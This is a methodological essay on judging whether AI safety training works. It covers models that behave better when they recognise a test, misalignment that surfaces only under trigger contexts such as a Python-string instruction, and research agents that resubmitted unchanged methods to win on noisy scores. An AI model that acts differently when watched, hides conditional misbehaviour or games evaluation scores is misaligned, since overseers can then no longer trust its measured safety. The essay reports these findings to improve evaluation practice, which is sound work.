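Honesty training could change the model's disposition, so that it deceives less in any situation. It could instead teach the model to recognise tests, and the model might then behave better only when it notices one. It could teach a style of writing, such as opening with "To be completely honest", that graders treat leniently. Or it could damage the model's abilities, so that it can't keep a lie consistent or writes text too garbled to count as deception. Extra runs make the estimate of the total effect more precise but don't separate these paths. Each one needs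 its own comparison between the treated and sham arms:

| Possible path to a lower score | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The model recognises tests more often | The same situations with signs of a test added or removed |
| The model has learned an answer format or style | The same situations in another format, with answers reworded before grading |
| The model is less capable | Tasks of similar difficulty that offer no reason to deceive |
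| The model refuses more often | Harmless requests |

None of these checks measures the disposition directly. The evidence that training changed it is that the effect on the score remains when the other ways training could change the score are blocked.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research studied training meant to stop models from scheming, which means pursuing hidden goals while appearing cooperative. Among other things, they measured how often a model took covert actions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, recount that the models' reasoning more often mentioned being tested as reinforcement learning went on. Schoen and colleagues also ran counterfactual tests of this reasoning and found that thinking about being tested makes models take fewer covert actions. Some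 of the measured improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test.

Mentions of testing also rose sharply after reinforcement learning on capabilities without anti-scheming training. A control model that skips this capabilities training would differ from the treated model in test awareness even if anti-scheming training had no effect on test awareness.

If a team can set a model's awareness itself, it can estimate how much of an effect passes through awareness. Suppose it finds the following in the honesty experiment:

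| | Sham training | Honesty training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts the model recognises as tests | 20% | 60% |
| Deception when the team makes the model think it's a test | 14% | 12% |
| Deception when the team makes the model think it isn't | 34% | 32% |
| Deception on the ordinary test | 30% | 20% |

The last row is a weighted average of the two above it. For the treated models, it is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 32 = 20%. If the treated models had recognised only 20% of the prompts as tests, like the controls, they would have deceived 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 32 = 28% of the time. So 2 points of the improvement come directly from honesty training, and the other 8 come from better recognition of tests. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, a developer could expect an improvement of only about 2 points.

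This calculation assumes that awareness has the same effect whether it arises naturally or the team induces it. It also assumes that the effect is similar on prompts that models recognise and prompts they don't.

### Why sorting the answers afterwards doesn't work

Discarding every answer in which the model mentions being tested, then comparing the arms on the rest, takes less work but can bias the comparison. Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias, because training has already affected which answers remain.

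Suppose half of the prompts are obvious tests, on which every model deceives 10% of the time, and half are subtle, on which every model deceives 50% of the time. Honesty training doesn't change these rates, but the treated models recognise all the obvious tests and say so, while the controls recognise none. Both arms deceive 30% of the time overall. After the team discards the answers that mention a test, the controls still average 30%, but the treated models have only subtle prompts left and average 50%, so the training appears to raise deception by 20 percentage points.

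*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) contains an example of this kind of bias. It reports an experiment on whether instructions to reason make language models worse at certain questions about uncertain situations. Assigning more reasoning made the answers worse. When the analysis instead used the number of steps the models wrote, the estimated effect became positive, because the models partly determined that number. Using the assigned condition as an instrument, which keeps only the variation in steps that the assignment caused, made the estimate negative again.

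Comparing answers to the same prompt removes some of the bias. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares answers that mention a test with answers that don't, using questions that produced both. It follows up a finding by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that the open model OLMo 3.1 mentioned being tested roughly twice as often as its predecessor, OLMo 3. The two share a base model and training data, but OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Within the same questions, the tendency to refuse more when mentioning a test seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but it varied a lot between checkpoints. This comparison still isn't random because, for example, a model that happens to think longer about a request may be more likely both to notice a test and to refuse.

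Goodfire and the institute found that models mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of answers, and that the refusal rate for harmful requests was 3 to 18 percentage points higher in those answers. Even at the top of both ranges, and if the whole gap were causal, this would raise the average refusal rate by only about 1.1 points (0.06 × 18). That is too little to explain a large safety gain, unless models often recognise tests without mentioning them.

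### Changing what the model believes

The team can avoid the bias by assigning awareness at random, adding a note to a random half of the prompts in each arm. This makes a factorial design with training and the note as the two factors. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a simple version, in an experiment on whether models' own values bias their answers. The note told the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test its behaviour. For almost all the models tested, the note increased mentions of testing and reduced the bias in their answers, in most cases by a lot.

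The team can measure how the note affects a model by testing that model alone, but it needs several training runs in each arm to show that honesty training changes the note's effect. Besides informing the model, a note that mentions testing its behaviour could act as a hint to behave well.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Heidari and colleagues describe an experiment in which Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements about testing into the reasoning of open models and found only a limited effect on the models' behaviour. But the research by Goodfire and the institute found that such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse one set of harmful requests more often. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) cites an experiment in which recognising a test rarely changed behaviour, and the changes that did occur went in different directions.

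Test awareness can also make a model look less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that some apparent scheming may be models acting out what they think researchers want to see, although it doesn't rule out real scheming. A team therefore can't assume that test awareness always makes a safety method look better, and has to measure its effect in both arms.

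Removing mentions of testing from a model's stated reasoning may not remove its awareness of being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels that say what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code more often in test-like situations. They then resampled the reasoning of one model, based on Nemotron, until no detected mention of testing remained. It still used type hints 7 points more often in test-like situations. In a smaller model based on Qwen, the remaining gap was 65 points. Because the researchers trained this habit deliberately, the experiment shows that a model can recognise a test without saying so, but not how common this is.

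To look for awareness of being tested, Heidari and colleagues applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of six open models. In all six, it could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance, but its readings barely predicted which answers mentioned a test. The tests were standard benchmarks and the conversations came from real users, so the classifier may have picked up the format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) supports this suspicion. When format and context were varied separately, the best open model scored only 0.62 at telling tests from real use, where 0.5 is chance, and several others fell to about chance.

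This suggests giving test prompts the format of ordinary use, though that may not work on stronger models that recognise tests by their content. Some training can also raise scores without any visible sign that the model knows it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored better on safety tests but never mentioned being tested. OpenAI suggested that its documents about aligned and misaligned AI might have had a similar effect.

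### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

A safety method can also improve behaviour on the usual test prompts but leave it unchanged elsewhere, even if the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the harmful data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable.

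To test the first remedy, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chats. On the eight questions commonly used to measure emergent misalignment, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to answer inside a Python string, which resembles the coding examples. The rate, averaged over several seeds, rose to 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for those trained on 90%. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under this instruction, so the instruction alone wasn't responsible.

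A trigger can be much less technical. In another dataset, 20% of the recipes were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary. The model trained on it gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a *fishing* trip were misaligned.

The second remedy worked better. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chats gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, about ten times the rate without it. Both rates are low, so the later training had removed most of the problem in both contexts.

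The third remedy often created new triggers. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including one that told them to be "maximally truth-seeking". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did so. In another experiment, even a prompt that meant the opposite of the training prompt could bring the bad behaviour back.

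These results also change how to interpret the control in which users asked for insecure code as teaching material. That request had seemed to prevent wider misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data with seven seeds. The models were almost never misaligned on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a teaching context similar to the one in training. Models trained on secure code were almost never misaligned in either case. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, so the result depends on the model as well as the context.

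The effect of a safety method can therefore differ between test contexts. If context c makes up a share p(c) of real use and the effect there is τ(c), the average effect is Σ p(c)τ(c). Suppose a remedy eliminates misaligned answers in 99% of conversations but leaves a rate of 25% in the other 1%. An ordinary test would show no misalignment, although 1 in 400 conversations would contain misaligned answers. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind these experiments, told Qureshi (2026) that a 1-in-1,000 chance of really misaligned behaviour would affect many people if a billion used the model.

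A team should test the models in at least three kinds of context: those that resemble the safety data, those that resemble the data that taught the bad behaviour, and those that resemble neither. The first kind matters because good behaviour can also be conditional, as in a model that is honest only with customers. The team should test the treated, sham and base models in every context, since an odd prompt may cause bad behaviour on its own. If nobody knows which training data caused the problem, as with a large collection of web text, the team can't list the likely triggers. The best available substitute is to sample contexts from real use, but this will probably miss rare triggers.

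### Choosing the best result

Suppose honesty training has no effect, so runs with or without it average 30% deception, with a standard deviation of 4 points across seeds. A team trains ten models with the method and keeps the one that deceives least. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so this model will deceive about 24% of the time. Compared with an average control run, the method appears to reduce deception by about 6 points.

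The chosen model may really be better than average, and a developer who ships it gets the benefit. But keeping the best of ten sham runs would have achieved the same. Testing the chosen model again on new prompts doesn't correct the mistake, because most of its advantage came from luck in training. If the choice of prompts adds 2 points of independent noise to each run's score, the best run will appear about 6.9 points better than average on the original prompts and about 5.5 points better on new ones. If the team instead trains the method again with new seeds, the expected gain is zero.

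Comparing the best run from each arm is fair if the developer would in practice train ten models and keep one, but it does not measure the average effect. A method that only made results more variable would look beneficial, because its best run would be better.

The same problem arises with the checkpoints of one run. If the true deception rate stays at 30% but each of eight checkpoints gets a score with 2 points of independent noise, the best score will be about 27%. Neighbouring checkpoints usually make similar errors, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

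Early stopping depends on a choice of this kind. Schreiber and Goldstein, whose results were inconsistent across seeds, searched seven runs that showed emergent misalignment for the last checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. By that point, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. But these checkpoints count as safe only because they were selected for showing no significant difference, and a non-significant difference can still be real. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer who fixed the stopping point at step 24 after the first run would have trained past the safe point in the second. Choosing a stopping point for each run could still work, but a separate test would have to show that the chosen checkpoints are safe.

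Dropping runs is another form of selection. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with a prompt meant to keep them from adopting Hitler's persona. The prompt failed in one model, which they report but exclude from their later analysis. The exclusion is reasonable if the question is whether models that *appear* cured still have triggers. But an estimate of how well the prompt works has to include the failed model, just as every run has to be analysed in the arm it was assigned to.

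Discarding individual answers can also make the score misleading. Many tests of emergent misalignment count only coherent answers, but training may affect how many answers are coherent. If 10 of a model's 100 answers are misaligned and another 50 are incoherent, its misalignment rate is 10% of all answers but 20% of coherent ones. Reporting both rates avoids the ambiguity.

The choice of questions can greatly affect the score. As Schreiber and Goldstein point out, the original experiment on emergent misalignment reported 20% misaligned answers on eight questions that the researchers had selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. Selecting the questions more than tripled the apparent rate, though it didn't create the effect, since models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Later experiments, including those by Dubiński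 and colleagues, often kept the same eight questions. Their comparisons between contexts remain fair because both sides use matching questions, but a rate of 25% on these questions doesn't mean that a quarter of all answers would be misaligned. To address the problem of small question sets, Domingues and colleagues created a benchmark of 3,202 items that gives separate results for eight behaviours.

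### Searching through 1,601 methods

AI systems can now test far more safety methods than people can, which makes selection a bigger problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. For each kind, five agents proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per method, saw the scores and tried again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total, about 160 for each behaviour.

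With a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of 150 useless methods would appear to gain nearly 11 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards. They also compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, who could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The best agent method won for all seven behaviours the humans worked on, but this partly compared a long search with single attempts.

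To guard against overfitting, Chen and colleagues scored each method on several benchmarks and hid another from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further, and they note that this made it part of the selection for those methods. For an independent test, they used Petri, in which one AI model converses with the model being tested and a judge model scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every behaviour and conversation length. They also worked on larger models. This required new training runs, so a lucky random seed is a less likely explanation for the improvement.

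This is good evidence that the search found methods that help, but weaker evidence that it found the best ones. Chen and colleagues put four deception methods from different parts of the ranking through Petri, an independent test. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7, so the winner did no better than an average method. They suggest several explanations, including a limit to what these small models can learn. The winner may also have ranked first partly by chance. For prompt injection, where hidden text gives the model instructions, the winner did slightly better than the middle method, at 2.1 compared with 2.5, and both were far below the untrained model's 8.7.

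Testing on only one hidden benchmark can give false reassurance. In a separate run, the agents tried to improve the score on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and their method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The method widened the gap by 12% on one other benchmark and closed 2% of it on another. But it closed 69% on the benchmark that had served as the hidden test in the main experiment, so a team that relied on that test alone would have concluded that the method generalised.

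The agents also exploited noise in the scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Human researchers can do the same unintentionally by rerunning disappointing experiments and keeping the good results.

Different checks protect against different errors:

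| Check | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same benchmark | Luck in the choice of prompts | A lucky run, or a method that only suits this benchmark |
| A different benchmark that played no part in the choice | A method that only suits the first benchmark | A lucky run, or test awareness that affects both benchmarks |
| New runs of the chosen method | A lucky run or checkpoint | Any flaw in the test itself |

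Even together, these checks don't replace a sham arm. Chen and colleagues compared their methods with models that received no further training, so some of the gains could come from ordinary extra training.

### Five safeguards, in order

1. **Fix the outcomes in advance.** Along with the list of planned runs and the exclusion rules, the team records the main outcome, the questions, the grader's instructions and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Chen and colleagues required something similar of their agents, which had to submit a description of each method before training and couldn't change it afterwards. The team can still explore other outcomes, as long as it reports them separately.

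2. **Hide the arm from the graders.** A script removes the model names, mixes the answers from both arms and sends them all to the same version of the grader. If treated models have a recognisable style, the grader may still be able to tell the arms apart. The team can check by asking the grader to guess the arm, and can have another model reword the answers if the guesses are better than chance. The instructions matter too. When Heidari and colleagues changed their judge's scale from 0–3 to 0–100 and rewrote its instructions, the share of answers from post-trained Olmo models that it flagged for test awareness rose from about 3–6% to 57–67%. People should therefore check a sample of the grades before anyone compares the arms.

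3. **Include tests unlike the training data.** They should differ in topic, format and system prompt, and some should look like ordinary use. The team should also keep the tests that resemble the training data, because those may reveal conditional misbehaviour.

4. **Check capability and refusals.** Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its confidence interval on a capability benchmark fell entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, this catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all of them passed. An equivalence test with a stated margin would be stricter. Refusals need a separate check. In a larger search on a model with 32 billion weights, the highest-scoring submission scored 48 on a 100-point safety scale but refused too many harmless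 requests, while the best acceptable one scored 21.6.

5. **Train the chosen method again.** The team starts new treated and sham runs with new seeds and scores them on a test that played no part in the choice. In the honesty example, that means four runs in each arm. The result of these runs is the estimate to report, even if it is smaller than the one that led the team to choose the method.
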